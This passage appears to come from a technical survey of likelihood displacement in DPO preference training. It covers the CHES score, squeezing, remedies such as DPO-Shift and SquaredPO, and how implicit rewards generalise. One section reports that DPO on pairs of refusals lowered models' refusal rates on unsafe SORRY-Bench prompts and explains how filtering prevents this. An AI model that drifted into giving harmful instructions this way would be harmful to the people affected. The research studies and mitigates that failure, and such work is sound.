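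w+·w− + Σ_z π(z|x) × w_z·(w+ − w−)

Here w+ and w− are the output vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens, and the sum covers all other tokens z. The first term is large when w+ and w− are similar. The sum is large when probable tokens have output vectors that point in the direction w+ − w−.

That direction also determines which other tokens gain most. Output vectors often encode meaning, so the vectors for No and Never may share a large component for negation. Subtracting one from the other removes that component, and the remainder may have little to do with No. In the example, the remainder points slightly away from No and towards Yes.

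Razin and colleagues tested this on prompts that present a statement and ask whether the model agrees, where each answer is a single token. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability at any point in training, averaged over ten prompts. Variants are the same word with different capitalisation or a leading space.

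| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variants of No, but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of No, but also yes and Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
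| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of Sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |

The size of the fall in a preferred answer's probability does not show how much damage it has done. In the largest fall, Llama-3-8B almost stopped answering "Yes", but this was harmless because the notable gains in probability were for "yes" and versions with a leading space. The catastrophic cases are those in which the preferred and rejected tokens have similar meanings.

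Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, competition between training examples, long answers or the SFT stage. These experiments show that none of these is necessary. Displacement occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one prompt with one-token answers, where capacity was ample and no examples competed. It also occurred without the SFT stage and with IPO.

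Adding training examples can further lower the probability of a preferred answer. Suppose the preferred token on one prompt is Yes, and the model gives Sure a probability of 0.20 and Maybe 0.05. Another prompt's label prefers Sure to Maybe. If the two prompts have similar hidden vectors, training on that label also raises the probability of Sure on the first prompt and lowers that of Yes, although the labels do not conflict. Razin and colleagues found that every pair of hidden vectors had a positive dot product for one set of prompts, so such interference may be common.

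### Longer answers and the CHES score

For answers with several tokens, displacement also depends on the hidden vectors along the way. The model predicts each token from a different hidden vector, because the text so far is different each time. Let H+ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts the tokens of y+, and H− the same sum for y−. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

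CHES(y+, y−) = H+·H− − ‖H+‖²

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. The formula has the same form as the condition for a single step, with sums of hidden vectors in place of the gradients. In the full theory, each dot product between two hidden vectors has its own coefficient, between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that most of these coefficients are positive in practice, so they set them all to 1. A developer can then calculate the score with one pass of the model over the data, before training.

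CHES, which Razin and colleagues describe as a measure of similarity, also depends on the size of each answer's summed hidden vectors, H+ for the preferred answer and H− for the rejected one. Identical answers score 0. If H− points in the same direction as H+ and is twice as large, the score is ‖H+‖². If it is half as large, the score is −½‖H+‖². The highest scores therefore go to pairs in which the rejected answer is similar and has the larger sum. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the dot products between the two answers' hidden vectors were positive, so extra tokens in the rejected answer usually raise the score. Razin and colleagues found that high-scoring pairs often have the longer rejected answer, and they corrected for length when they used the score to filter data about refusals.

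To test the uncorrected score, they ranked all the pairs in a dataset and took five subsets of 512 pairs from the bottom, the top, and around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They ran DPO three times on each subset. On UltraFeedback, the order of the subsets by score exactly matched their order by change in the probability of preferred answers, for every model. The highest-scoring pairs led to severe displacement, while the lowest-scoring pairs made preferred answers more probable. The results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO.

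They repeated the test with edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. Pal and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that pairs with a small edit distance cause displacement, and had shown this in controlled settings. A plausible explanation is that when two answers share an opening, its probability cancels out of the gap, so the loss does not change if the opening becomes less likely. After the answers diverge, the model often predicts the same words from nearly the same context, so the upward and downward pushes largely cancel.

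On UltraFeedback, however, edit distance did not predict displacement. In almost every subset that Razin and colleagues chose by edit distance, preferred answers became more probable on average, and the few decreases were small. The dot product of the two answers' last hidden vectors did no better. Neither measure directly tracks which answer is longer, so the experiment does not show how much of the score's success comes from length.

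Researchers still often refer to CHES. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links displacement to pairs of answers that are similar by measures like CHES, which depend on the model as well as the text.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, examine what happens when training lowers the probability of the rejected answer. They show that lowering the probability of an unlikely token moves probability mainly to the token that was already most likely, which they call the squeezing effect.

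Suppose there are four tokens, A to D. The table shows how one gradient step, with a step size of 1, changes the logits.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 15% | 4% | 1% |
| Push D down | 89.0% | 8.7% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Push A down | 74.3% | 19.8% | 4.7% | 1.1% |
| Push C up and D down | 75.3% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 0.3% |

D started with a probability of only 1%, but pushing it down nearly halves the probabilities of B and C and raises A's by 9 percentage points. The gradient raises every other logit in proportion to the token's probability, so A's logit rises by 0.8 and C's by only 0.04. Pushing A down instead spreads its probability over the other tokens. Ren and Sutherland use this to explain why DPO works better on answers that the model has just written. Those answers are likely under the model, whereas rejected answers from a fixed dataset often come from other models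 or people and can be very unlikely.

"Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning" trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback and tracked the probabilities of many kinds of answer. During DPO, preferred answers, rejected answers and rephrased versions of both all became less probable. To find where the probability had gone, the paper measured the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answer, given the actual words before it. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, so the model had become much more certain of its most likely next token. These tokens do not necessarily form a sentence or a good answer.

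The fall in probability was worse when SFT had run for longer before DPO. When Ren and Sutherland used SFT to make the rejected answers more likely too before starting DPO, the probability of other answers fell more slowly during DPO, as their explanation predicts.

Squeezing alone cannot explain why preferred answers become less likely, because DPO also pushes the preferred answer up. In the table's last row, this upward push cancels the squeeze on C. Razin and colleagues prove that if answers have one token and the hidden vector is fixed, as in Ren and Sutherland's analysis, DPO on a single pair never lowers the preferred answer's probability. In longer answers, the upward and downward pushes act on tokens that follow different openings, so they need not cancel. Squeezing could therefore still lower the probability of preferred answers in real training, but the single-token analysis does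 not prove that it does.

DPO pushes less on pairs it already separates well, which should limit squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, argues that this is often not enough. When the rejected answer is already very unlikely (an "easy negative"), the loss is small, but the downward push can still be disproportionately large and noisy.

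### A fall as part of learning

*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looks at the policy that training aims for instead of the steps towards it. It divides each answer's probability under that policy by its probability under the reference policy, scales the ratios to add up to 1, and calls the result the differential information distribution. The entropy of this distribution, a measure of its spread, is high if training favours many different answers and low if it favours a few.

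They argue that when this entropy exceeds the reference model's, training spreads probability more evenly. Preferred answers are often already likely under the reference model, so they lose probability to a wider range of answers. On this view, displacement is integral to learning a task such as following instructions, where many different styles and qualities matter.

A small example shows a weakness in the argument. Suppose the reference model gives three answers with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, so its entropy is 0.80 nats.

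| Trained policy | Most likely answer | Entropy of the scaled ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | falls | 1.02 |
| 85%, 10%, 5% | rises | 1.00 |

Both entropies are well above 0.80, but only the policy in the first row has spread its probability out. Any small change to the reference gives ratios close to 1 for every answer, so the entropy is high whether the policy becomes more or less varied. Won and colleagues support their claim with a qualitative argument and do not prove it.

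Their measurements are also mixed. Using Mistral 7B, they estimated the entropy of the preferences in UltraFeedback at 464 to 696, depending on β, compared with 375 for the reference. On the Magpie-Pro dataset, the estimates were 694 to 882, compared with 418. Preferred answers became less probable on both datasets, as predicted. But their four estimates from DPO policies trained on Magpie-Pro ranged from 236 to 426, and only one was above the reference's 418. They flag the lowest value as a possible outlier.

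They also built a version of DPO that raises the probability of preferred answers without raising that of rejected ones. Trained on Magpie-Pro, it won 19.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of instruction following, while ordinary DPO won between 18.5% and 23.4% depending on β. Trained on a second dataset, it won 24.0%, while ordinary DPO won between 25.4% and 30.0%. The modified version did better on knowledge questions. These results suggest that preventing the fall in the probability of preferred answers can worsen instruction following. However, the two methods also differ in how they optimise, so the results do not show that the fall itself improves the answers.

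### Where the explanations disagree

In a single training step, the preferred answer's probability falls if the push against the rejected answer is strong enough and acts on the same parameters. Most of these explanations fit this condition, but they differ on what causes it to be met and on which answers gain probability.

| Explanation | When preferred answers fall | Which answers gain |
|---|---|---|
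| Embedding geometry | The two answers have similar hidden or output vectors | Those in the direction of the difference between the two |
| Near-identical answers | The two texts differ by only a few words | Not specified |
| Squeezing | The rejected answer is very unlikely and one other answer dominates | The answer that was already most likely |
| Differential information | The preferences favour a wide variety of answers | Many answers that the reference rarely gives |

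The single-token experiments are evidence against squeezing in that setting. The preferred token began with an average probability between 0.65 and 0.99, so it was usually the most likely token. Squeezing should have raised its probability, but the probability fell. Embedding geometry predicts that it can fall, and helps to explain why "Yes" became more likely when the model was trained to prefer "No" to "Never". With long answers from other sources, squeezing is a more plausible explanation, because the preferred answer is rarely the model's most likely output. Embedding geometry is less informative there, because Razin and colleagues could not determine in general which long answers become more likely.

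The squeezing and differential-information explanations predict opposite changes in how varied the model's answers are. Ren and Sutherland expect probability to concentrate on the tokens the model already rates most likely, and they observed this. Won and colleagues expect probability to spread more widely. Both could be right about different data, since Ren and Sutherland assume that the answers in the dataset are unlikely under the reference model, while Won and colleagues assume that the preferred ones are likely. A developer could check which effect occurred by measuring how varied the model's own answers are before and after training, since the probabilities of the labelled answers do not show this.

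Like direct preference methods, GRPO pushes down bad answers. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO and uses a score to identify harmful tokens before each update. When training raises the probability of the wrong answer, GRPO's separate reward stays the same, but DPO's implicit reward for that answer rises too.

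## When the fall in probability does harm, and how it is prevented

When a preferred answer loses probability, other answers gain it, and the harm depends on which answers those are. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign when the probability moves from a refusal to a reworded refusal, and catastrophic when the model starts giving harmful instructions where it used to refuse. The training log can look the same in both cases because it covers only the labelled answers.

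### Why some fall is normal

Many developers fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers before running DPO. The reference model's own answers then resemble the preferred ones, so an average over the preferred answers is close to an average over the reference's answers:

average implicit reward of preferred answers ≈ E_ref(β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))) = −β × KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The last step is the definition of the forward KL with its sign reversed. A KL divergence is never negative, so the average starts at zero and falls below zero as soon as the policy differs from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues use this argument in their study of over-optimisation to explain why the fall is expected. The average is negative even at the exact optimum. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the log-ratio averages −0.243 over the reference's answers, although the policy has improved.

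Song and colleagues question the premise, arguing that it is more realistic for the reference model to write both answers in a pair, which makes the preferred answers better than its typical ones. The identity then applies to the average over both answers. If the reference model draws pairs from A, B and C and people choose between them as Bradley–Terry predicts, the optimal policy's log-ratio averages −0.04 for preferred answers and −0.45 for rejected ones. The identity therefore explains only a much smaller fall in the probability of preferred answers. It also holds for a policy that has moved towards nonsense, so a fall that it shows to be normal may still be harmful.

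Rafailov and colleagues also found that as the average implicit reward of held-out preferred summaries dropped, the win rate of their models' summaries first rose and then fell. They conclude that falling probabilities are not necessarily a problem, and that improvement under the standard procedure even requires them. But if the identity holds, the average implicit reward is just another measure of distance from the reference model. The result then repeats the over-optimisation curve, and it cannot separate the effect of falling probabilities from the effect of moving away from the reference model.

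### When better answers lie outside the data

Song and colleagues offer a different defence. The best answer to a prompt is often missing from the dataset, so a policy that learns to give it must take probability from other answers, possibly including the preferred ones.

Suppose the reference model gives each of three answers a third of the time, and the policy's shared parameters keep answer 2's implicit reward midway between those of answers 1 and 3. Every label compares answer 1 with answer 2, and 73% favour answer 2. At β = 1, DPO fits answer 2's implicit reward 1 above answer 1's, which puts answer 3's 1 above answer 2's. The policy then gives the three answers 9%, 24% and 67% of the time, so the preferred answer has fallen from 33% to 24%. The model has improved if answer 3 is better than answer 2 and got worse if answer 3 is the worst of the three, but DPO produces the same policy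 in both cases because no label involves answer 3.

Song and colleagues simulated both possibilities. In the first simulation, 16 numerical features described each of 100 answers and determined its reward. The 10,000 labelled pairs covered only 50 of the answers, and the best answer was not among them. Both DPO and reinforcement learning lowered the average log-probability of preferred answers and raised that of the best answer. The second simulation had 500 answers, half of them covered by the data, and no features, so nothing the policy learned about one answer carried over to another. DPO again moved probability to the unseen answers, but the data gave no indication of which of them were good.

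Real language models generalise from one answer to another, which makes them more like the first simulation, but the defence holds only if they generalise correctly.

### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues found a case in which models learned the wrong behaviour. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, and used two models that already refused most of these prompts, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt. A judge model classed each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and a refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. When both answers were of the same kind, a reward model chose the preferred one. The researchers then ran DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

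| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the drop on the test prompts was similar. No training pair had a non-refusal labelled as better than a refusal. The training did not reward helpfulness either, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

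This happened because the models already refused so often that both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. DPO therefore mostly trained the models to prefer one refusal to another, much as in the experiments that trained models to prefer "No" to "Never". Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the way the reward model scored refusals was not the cause.

Razin and colleagues also trained the models on each kind of tied pair separately. Refusal rates dropped both with pairs of refusals and with pairs of non-refusals. The drop with pairs of refusals is more informative. A drop with pairs of non-refusals is less surprising, because the preferred answer in those pairs is compliant.

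This failure affects the reward as well as the policy. An answer's implicit reward is positive if training has raised its probability and negative if training has lowered it. So when probability moves from a refusal to a harmful answer, the implicit reward ranks the harmful answer higher, even though every label that compares the two kinds of answer favours refusal. An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs might also misjudge unfamiliar answers, but the developer could test it before training the policy.

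The experiment used one benchmark and models of 2 and 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues point out that direct methods have often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign there. The risk is greater when a developer trains an already well-behaved model again, as in procedures with several rounds of preference training.

### Mathematics

Displacement should be more dangerous in mathematics, where most possible answers are wrong. Even there, a fall in the probability of one correct solution is harmless if that probability goes to other correct solutions. Harm depends on the total probability of reaching the right result, which a developer can estimate by sampling solutions and checking them.

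There is little direct evidence on whether the fall does harm. Chen and colleagues, who derived the condition under which a single training step lowers the preferred answer's probability, tested two models on mathematics after DPO on general preference data. They used GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and MATH, which is harder. They compared ordinary DPO with a version that uses reward calibration, their remedy for displacement.

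| Model | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, calibrated | MATH, DPO | MATH, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 37.6% | 38.2% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7% | 35.7% | 24.5% | 25.4% |

All four differences are smaller than one standard error, so limiting displacement on general data had no measurable effect on mathematics performance. The effect could differ when the labelled pairs are themselves solutions, where a correct and an incorrect answer may share most of their steps.

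### Removing the pairs that cause it

Razin and colleagues prevent the harm by filtering the data. They ranked the refusal pairs by a length-normalised version of the CHES score, which uses the model's hidden vectors to predict displacement, and kept the 5% with the lowest scores. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to score low, so filtering favoured the pairs that could teach the model when to refuse. DPO on the full dataset had lowered the refusal rate, but DPO on this subset raised it. Adding a supervised term to DPO on the full dataset also prevented the drop, but the refusal rate ended up lower than with filtering.

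Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again when the researchers kept more. The method needs only one pass of the model over the data to compute the scores, but it discards at least 85% of the labels. Another option is to collect answers that differ more from each other. When the researchers used human-labelled answers from a varied set of models, DPO made the preferred answers more probable and refusals did not drop.

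*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* argues that filtering discards useful comparisons. Its method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model and checks whether each one raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. It combines the results into an update, so the model can learn from similar pairs without using the DPO loss on them. The paper reports higher length-controlled win rates than existing direct methods. Its objection to filtering is stronger for general conversation than for the refusal data, where discarding a comparison between two refusals loses little useful information.

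### Rebalancing the two pushes

Several remedies keep all the pairs but change how hard training pushes on each answer. Suppose the loss gives weight a to raising the preferred answer and weight b to lowering the rejected one. With g+ and g− as the two gradients and ρ > 0 as the cosine of the angle between them, Chen and colleagues show that a small step on one pair avoids lowering the preferred answer or raising the rejected one when

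ρ × ‖g−‖/‖g+‖ ≤ a/b ≤ (1/ρ) × ‖g−‖/‖g+‖

This range is called the disentanglement band. If ρ = 0.8 and the rejected answer's gradient is 1.5 times as long as the preferred one's, the band runs from 1.2 to 1.875. DPO always has a/b = 1, which is below this band, so the probabilities of both answers fall.

A supervised term raises a by rewarding the policy for making the preferred answer more likely. Unlike DPO's weight, the weight of this term does not shrink on pairs that the policy already separates well, so a/b can keep growing. Chen and colleagues found that with a method that uses such a term, a/b often rose above the band and both answers became more probable.

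DPO-Shift lowers b instead. Yang and colleagues multiply the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor f between 0 and 1:

−log σ(r̂(x, y+) − f × r̂(x, y−))

In the example, f = 0.8 gives a/b = 1.25, which is inside the band, but f = 0.95 gives only 1.05. The DPO-Shift paper proves that a smaller f helps the preferred answer more after one step but usually narrows the reward gap, and it recommends values close to 1. In its experiments, DPO-Shift did better than DPO on MT-Bench and in a win-rate test. The drawback for the reward is that the fitted gap is no longer a Bradley–Terry difference between two scores, because the loss now treats an answer's log-ratio differently depending on whether the answer won or lost.

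*ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the factor during training. It sets a target reward gap that grows with the length of the two answers. The factor stays near 1 while the gap is below the target and shrinks once the gap exceeds it, which weakens the push against the rejected answer.

They tested ACPO on InternVL3, a family of models that handle images and text. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the average implicit reward of preferred answers ended near 10 under ACPO, compared with 2 under DPO, and the gap between preferred and rejected answers was slightly larger under ACPO. Since 2 is above zero, DPO had not displaced the preferred answers on average, although their reward had fallen from an earlier peak. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in an image, DPO lowered the score from 88.48 to 86.89 and ACPO raised it to 89.22. DPO-Shift reached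 89.00, so most of the gain did not require an adjustable factor. The training data are proprietary, so others cannot repeat the experiment exactly.

Reward calibration, the method behind the mathematics scores, sets a/b to ‖g−‖/‖g+‖, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. It estimates the two gradient lengths from the model's output layer, or from the last adapter layers when only adapters are trained. Calibration increased the training time for Mistral-7B from 11 hours to 11.4. With it, the probability of preferred answers more often held steady while that of rejected answers fell. On AlpacaEval 2, the calibrated Pythia 2.8B model won 70.6% of comparisons with the ordinary DPO model.

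Calibration raised Mistral-7B's average benchmark score from 24.3 with ordinary DPO to 36.4, but this gain is less impressive because DPO had done so badly. The DPO model scored 22.7% on ARC, about what guessing would give on a test of mostly four-way multiple-choice questions. Most other methods averaged around 36 without calibration. For Qwen2.5-7B, where DPO had not failed, the gain was only 0.5 points.

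### Holding the pair's total steady

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, penalise any change in the combined probability of the two answers. Let π̄ be an answer's probability after length normalisation, which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. With a length-normalised DPO loss, they add

λ × (log((π̄(y+|x) + π̄(y−|x)) / (π̄_ref(y+|x) + π̄_ref(y−|x))))²

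The penalty is zero when the two answers' total probability is the same as under the reference model, so probability can move from the rejected answer to the preferred one without being penalised.

They also found that in Llama 3.1 8B after DPO, most tokens' log-ratios lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each answer was typically around −10. One such token makes the whole answer about 22,000 times less likely, even if the other tokens' probabilities are unchanged. This helps to explain how a model can improve while its preferred answers become far less probable. The penalty acts mainly on these unlikely tokens.

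Im and colleagues compared their method with DPO, DPO plus a supervised term, and DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty when the preferred answer becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the change in average score on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks in brackets.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 7B |
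|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.17 | 18.84 | 4.50 |
| DPO | 23.66 (−2.80) | 21.72 (−3.25) | 8.96 (−1.58) |
| DPO with supervised term | 20.11 (+3.88) | 4.12 (+0.53) | 2.69 (−4.89) |
| DPO-Positive | 18.22 (+0.81) | 15.92 (+1.38) | 4.42 (+1.28) |
| Normalised DPO | 25.48 (−0.98) | 24.97 (+3.04) | 9.88 (+0.72) |

Normalised DPO had the best win rate on all three models, and its benchmark scores either fell less than DPO's or rose. The probability of preferred answers stayed similar throughout training. An ablation showed that the penalty improved results beyond length normalisation alone. Adding the same penalty to SimPO gave mixed results.

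DPO-Positive left win rates about the same or lower. The supervised term led to even lower win rates on Llama and OLMo, possibly because it trains a model to imitate the dataset's preferred answers, which may be worse than what the model already writes. The supervised term also made the implicit reward less accurate. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, Llama's reward accuracy was 37.7%, compared with 74.7% for DPO.

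Keeping the total steady has a drawback if Song and colleagues are right about extrapolation. In the three-answer example, the total probability of answers 1 and 2 falls from 67% to 33% as the policy shifts towards answer 3. A penalty on that fall would discourage this shift whether answer 3 was the best or the worst.

### Changing the divergence

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the KL penalty. The DPO loss also follows from an optimisation problem whose penalty covers only the labelled answers. With z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), this penalty is the sum of π_ref × z log z over those answers, and each term is lowest at z = 1/e, about 0.37. The penalty is therefore smallest when every labelled answer has about 37% of its reference probability. They prove that the optimal policy for this problem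 cuts each labelled answer's probability at least that far if some unlabelled answer has an equal or higher reward.

Their method, SquaredPO, replaces z log z with ½(log z)², which is lowest at z = 1. The implicit reward changes accordingly:

DPO: β log z

SquaredPO: β (log z)/z

The new reward grows until z reaches e (about 2.7), then declines. An answer that has become twice as likely gets the same reward as one that has become four times as likely, so this reward is harder to interpret than a log-ratio. But the policy needs to change much less to fit the labels. If the preferred answer's probability does not change, SquaredPO at β = 0.01 can create a reward gap of 1 by cutting the rejected answer to 3.4% of its reference probability. DPO would have to cut it to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of its reference probability.

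Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR and measured its win rate against the untrained model.

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO prevented the decline but barely improved on the untrained model. Preferred answers still lost probability, though less than under DPO. Of the preferred answers whose probability fell during the first pass, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. The researchers did not tune SquaredPO's settings, so tuning may improve it. They proved that their condition on the divergence is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

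### Probability and quality compared

| Remedy | What it changes | Preferred answer's probability | Quality of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHES filtering | Which pairs remain | Rose on low-scoring pairs in other datasets | Refusals recovered |
| Supervised term | Adds a push on the preferred answer | Can rise along with the rejected answer's | Refusals recovered, but win rates fell below DPO's |
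| DPO-Positive | Penalises a fall below the reference | Protected by design | Win rates no better than before training, or worse |
| DPO-Shift | Weakens the push on the rejected answer | Higher than under DPO | Better than DPO on MT-Bench |
| ACPO | Weakens that push once the gap is large enough | Well above the reference | Fewer invented objects in images |
| Reward calibration | Balances the pushes by gradient length | More often steady | Large gains where DPO had failed, otherwise small |
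| Normalised DPO | Penalises changes in the pair's total | Roughly steady | Better than DPO on three models |
| SquaredPO | Replaces the KL divergence | Falls less | No decline with long training, but little gain |

Restoring the preferred answer's probability is neither necessary nor sufficient for better output. SquaredPO protected quality even though that probability still fell, while DPO-Positive directly protects the probability but did not improve the win rate. Developers therefore have to compare these methods using samples from the trained model. This is easy for refusals, because a classifier can detect whether the probability moved to another refusal or to a harmful answer, but there is no comparably simple test for open-ended conversation.

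## How well the implicit reward ranks answers it has not seen

A model trained with DPO can both write answers and score them with its implicit reward. The alternative is to train an explicit reward model on the same pairs, from the same starting model and with the same loss. Errors in the labels then affect both rewards, so any difference between them comes from the implicit form. The usual measure is accuracy on held-out pairs, though it does not reliably predict the policy's win rate.

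### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the two rewards on Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback or Arena, a set of conversations in which users compared two chatbots. They then tested it on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. The table averages their results over the three models.

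| Training data | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |

On familiar data, the explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52% of the experiments. On other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%, and the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less at most. The average accuracy of both rewards fell by 5 to 17 points on new datasets, which is more than the 3% average gap between them.

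The other datasets differ from the training data in both prompts and answers, so Lin and colleagues also tested the two changes separately with Gemma 2B. In one test they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but used answers from Llama 3 8B models. In the other they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The explicit reward did better than the implicit reward in both.

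They then measured the effect on iterative DPO, in which the policy generates new answers, a reward scores them, and DPO trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. They used Gemma 2B, with eight answers per prompt, on prompts that had not been used to train the rewards. The figures are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

| Reward that labels new pairs | After ordinary DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
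|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The implicit reward produced just over a quarter of the improvement that the explicit reward did. This result comes from one small model, but it suggests that a few points of accuracy can make a large difference when the reward is used to label training data.

### How one training step changes each reward

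Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how each reward generalises from one answer to another. An explicit reward model reads the whole prompt and answer, produces a hidden vector h(x, y), and takes its dot product with a trained vector u:

r(x, y) = u·h(x, y)

Suppose the model takes one training step on a labelled pair. To find how this changes the reward of some other answer y′ to a prompt x′, they hold the hidden vectors fixed and let training change only the last layer. For the explicit reward, that layer is u, and the change is

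η × g × h(x′, y′)·(h(x, y+) − h(x, y−))

Here η is the step size and g is the weight on the pair, as in the DPO gradient. The new answer gains reward if its hidden vector is closer in direction to the preferred answer's than to the rejected answer's. Hidden vectors tend to encode meaning, so training on "yes" can raise the reward of "certainly" even if "certainly" never appears in the data.

For the implicit reward, the last layer contains one output vector per token. The change, for a small step, is

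η × g × β² × (Σ ρ(y+) × h′ₖ·h⁺ₗ − Σ ρ(y−) × h′ₖ·h⁻ₗ)

Each sum runs over every pairing of a token in the new answer with a token in the training answer. The vector h′ₖ is the one from which the model predicts the new answer's kth token, and h⁺ₗ and h⁻ₗ are the corresponding vectors for the lth tokens of y+ and y−. The coefficient ρ depends on the tokens themselves. Let a be the new answer's token and b the training answer's token, and let p and q be the model's next-token probabilities at those two places. Then

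ρ = 1(a = b) − q(a) − p(b) + Σ_z p(z) × q(z)

where 1(a = b) is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise.

Matching tokens always give a positive coefficient. Different tokens can give a negative one, especially when each would be likely in the other's place. Suppose that in both places the model gives "yes" a probability of 60%, "certainly" 30% and some third token 10%. If the preferred answer has "yes", the coefficient is 0.26 for a new answer with "yes" and −0.44 for one with "certainly". Raising the probability of one word lowers that of the other, even though they mean the same thing. The signs flip for the rejected answer, so lowering the probability of "no" can raise that of "nope".

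### Answers made of unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues turn this into a theorem. It assumes that the hidden vectors stay fixed, that every answer in the training data is a single token, that both kinds of reward can fit the training pairs perfectly, and that the step size is small enough. The test pairs consist of single tokens that appear in no training answer. Under these conditions:

- The implicit reward's accuracy is exactly 50% throughout training, whatever the hidden vectors are.
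- The explicit reward eventually ranks correctly every test pair that the max-margin separator ranks correctly. This separator is the shortest vector u whose reward puts the preferred answer ahead by at least 1 in every training pair.

The result for the implicit reward follows because a DPO step on one pair changes only the output vectors of the two tokens in that pair. The logits of unseen tokens stay fixed, so their probabilities all change by the same factor and their implicit rewards stay equal. An explicit reward helps only if the hidden vectors already arrange answers by meaning.

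In real training the hidden vectors also change, which can change the reward of an unseen token, as happened to "Yes" in the earlier example where one label preferred "No" to "Never". Razin and colleagues therefore trained all the parameters in a controlled test. They used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and wrote four preferred answers that agreed, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected ones that disagreed, such as "My judgement: never". After training four small models on 80 prompts, they tested the rewards on paraphrases such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope".

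| Test answers | Prompts | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Training and new | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 2.2% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | New | 1.9% | 100% |

An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing, and it means the implicit reward had learned to rank the paraphrases almost exactly backwards. This fits the competition between tokens better than it fits the ties predicted by the theorem. The result for the explicit reward also fits the theory. Before any training, the max-margin separator correctly ranked every paraphrased pair for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for the base models.

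The test is artificial, though, because the preferred and rejected answers always had different openings, so a reward could separate them by wording alone. The same coefficients appear in the theory behind the CHES score, and most were positive on real answers, so a reversal this complete should be rare in practice.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, three times each. They trained on either 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from the RewardMATH dataset. GPT-4.1 paraphrased and translated the UltraFeedback test answers. Further mathematics and code pairs came from *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models.

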